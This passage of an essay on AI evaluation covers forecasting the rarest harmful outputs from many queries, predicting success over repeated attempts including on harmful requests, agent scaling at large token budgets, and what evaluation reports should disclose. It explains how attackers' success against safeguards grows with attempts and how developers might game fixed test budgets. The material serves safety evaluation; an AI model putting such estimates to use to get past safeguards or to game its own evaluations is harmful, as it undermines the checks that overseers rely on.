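because a result from the theory of extreme values suggests that the highest scores should then rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution behind it.

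Suppose that the most dangerous query in 100 has a probability of about 0.03%, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of about 1.8%. Their natural logarithms are about −8 and −4, so ten times as many queries halves the size of the logarithm. If this pattern continues, the logarithm will be −2 for 10,000 queries and −1 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 14% and 37%. A tester who had seen nothing worse than 1.8% would therefore expect a serious problem after release.

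The researchers tested the method with questions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that accurate.

The remaining forecasts were sometimes far off. The average error over all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the misses must have averaged at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. A smaller experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku had a much lower average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude.

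The direction of the errors also matters for safety, because overestimating risk is usually the safer mistake. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a log-normal distribution. In another experiment, however, Jones and colleagues found that the overestimate grew with the length of the forecast.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. The later queries came from the same source as the earlier ones, whereas a real attacker changes tactics after a failure. The method also predicts only the effect of more queries, so it can't be used to predict what one agent would do if it worked a thousand times longer.

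#### Predicting success over many attempts

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) project the share of problems a model will solve at least once in $k$ attempts. A common approach is to measure that share for small $k$ and extend a straight line on logarithmic axes. They found that this often worked badly and sometimes predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the problems.

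They instead estimate how the success rates vary from problem to problem. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They choose the parameters that best explain the observed successes and failures, then calculate

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right].$$

If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=9$, the average success rate is 10% and the formula simplifies to $k/(k+9)$. The model would solve 53% of the problems within ten attempts and 92% within 100. If every problem had a success rate of exactly 10%, the model would solve practically all of them within 100 attempts. The difference comes from problems the model has very little chance of solving.

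Those hard problems determine the results at large budgets, so Kazdan and colleagues spend most of the test budget on them. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts. They checked the predictions on programming and mathematics problems and on harmful requests, using data with 10,000 attempts per problem. Their method was the most accurate for nearly every budget and number of attempts they tried.

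The method assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success as the last, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from their mistakes. The researchers made 10,000 attempts per problem, so they couldn't check predictions about success rates much below one in 10,000. They say developers with far more data may do well enough with a fitted line.

#### When the curve changes shape

A projection assumes that whatever shaped the curve at small budgets will continue to shape it at large ones. Kazdan and colleagues show how this can fail when the share of unsolved problems is the sum of two terms that shrink at different speeds. Take an invented benchmark on which the unsolved share after $k$ attempts is

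$$\frac{0.6}{k}+\frac{0.1}{k^{0.1}}.$$

The first term represents ordinary problems, which the model soon solves, and the second represents a few very hard ones. An evaluator who measures the results at one and ten attempts and extends a straight line on logarithmic axes gets this projection:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share unsolved | 70% | 13.9% | 6.9% | 5.1% |
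| Projected share unsolved | 70% | 13.9% | 2.8% | 0.6% |

At 1,000 attempts, the true share is about nine times the projected share. More data at one to ten attempts wouldn't help much, because the ordinary problems hide the hard ones in that range.

Agents that work on one problem for a long time can slow down too. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It compared each agent with independent sampling, where the agent starts again many times and the best result is kept. If one set of samples is ten times as large as another, the best result comes from the larger set ten times out of 11. Those odds of 10 to 1 are worth 400 points on the Elo scale, so independent sampling gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens.

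At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, because they could build on their earlier work. At the largest budgets, all of them gained less than 400 when averaged over the benchmarks, so a projection from the early part of their curves would have been too optimistic. An evaluator who wanted the strongest result at 100 million tokens would have done better to split the later tokens among new runs.

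A curve can also bend upwards. No run below 30 million tokens completed the simulated attack The Last Ones, so an evaluator could not have projected the later rise in the completion rate from those runs. An evaluator can instead project how many of the attack's 32 steps an agent completes, though the last steps may be harder than the first.

Newer models often have differently shaped curves, so an evaluator can't safely reuse an older model's curve for a newer one. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) tries to predict both a model's starting performance and how fast it improves during a long task from its results on other benchmarks. AISI still lists how to estimate high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question.

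Evaluators can at least test a projection before relying on it. They can fit it to results at lower spending levels, publish a forecast for the highest level, and only then run the system at that level. If the forecast failed, it would show that the curve relating performance to spending had changed shape. A successful forecast would justify some confidence about the next level up, but much less about performance at a thousand times the spending.

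It is easier to check whether a curve is still rising at the largest budget tested. McFadyen and colleagues measure its slope there by comparing the score $y$ at the limit with the score at half the limit:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap})-y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}2}.$$

They describe the remaining growth as weak if it is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. That is a demanding standard for a small test. With 100 tasks run five times each, two late successes put a curve above the threshold. On the 12 FrontierMath problems, one late success among 60 runs implies a slope of 5.5 points. AISI is working on a related idea, a "minimum informative budget", which it would set by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve new tasks.

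### What a report should state

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets and describing the test procedure in full. Together with Brown's call for score curves and high-spending danger tests, this implies that a report should state:

- the score at each budget, and whether it was still rising at the largest
- how the test divided the budget between long runs and repeated attempts
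- how many answers the system could submit, and what feedback it received
- whether a higher score came from solving new tasks, solving old ones more reliably, or using less compute
- for a safety claim, which users or attackers could afford the tested budget

AISI and Irregular also recommend reporting the limits on turns, time and cost, since any of these can end a run before the tokens run out. The HealthBench runs show that reports should also state the amount actually spent, because agents may stop long before the limit. These figures don't reveal how many versions, settings and problems the developer tried, so a developer could follow every recommendation and still publish only the curve that came out best by chance.

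Cost is usually a weak objection for a developer. At AISI's average of $10 a run, ten runs on each of 100 hacking tasks would cost $10,000. The objection is stronger for outside evaluators, who may have neither the money nor the time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising compute costs are putting financial pressure on them, and some say they now get far less time with a model before its release. Developers that want credible outside tests could supply the compute.

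Evaluators can also save money by testing weak candidates less. Successive halving gives every system a small share of the testing budget, drops the worse half, and continues testing the rest with more. Srinivasan and Menzies found that this usually picked an affordable agent that was indistinguishable, on the full data, from the best affordable one, at 6.6% of the cost of testing everything. The saving was smaller when the evaluator didn't know the cost of each task beforehand or needed to find the exact best agent. The method gives weak candidates fewer tasks but doesn't shorten their runs. This matters because a ten-minute limit in *ScienceIDE* would have eliminated Fable in a contest with Astra.

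A developer can publish its scores at full spending, half and a tenth without revealing the total, so secrecy is a better reason to withhold the exact bill than to withhold these scores. ARC Prize's two results for o3 were useful for this kind of comparison even though the dollar cost was uncertain. Relative figures show whether a result needed most of the hardware, but a customer or security official can't use them to work out who could afford to repeat it. For those readers, a developer could give the cost to the nearest power of ten or let an auditor check the bill in private.

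If a developer publishes the cost per success on a test of dangerous capabilities, attackers learn how much to budget. The developer might reasonably give that figure only to governments and outside evaluators, and publish the largest budget at which the model failed.

Once everyone reports scores at $10, $100 and $1,000, developers will have a reason to tune their systems for exactly those amounts. Some of this tuning would be useful, because customers have budgets too, and the agents in the circuit study wasted less when they knew theirs. But a developer could also shift computing to where evaluators don't count it. If evaluators count tokens, the developer can use a larger model that does more computing per token. If they leave out the tokens of a second model that checks the answers, the developer can shift work to that model. Evaluators can make this harder by counting the cost of the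 whole system in dollars. They can also test at an additional budget that they don't announce until the developer has submitted its system.
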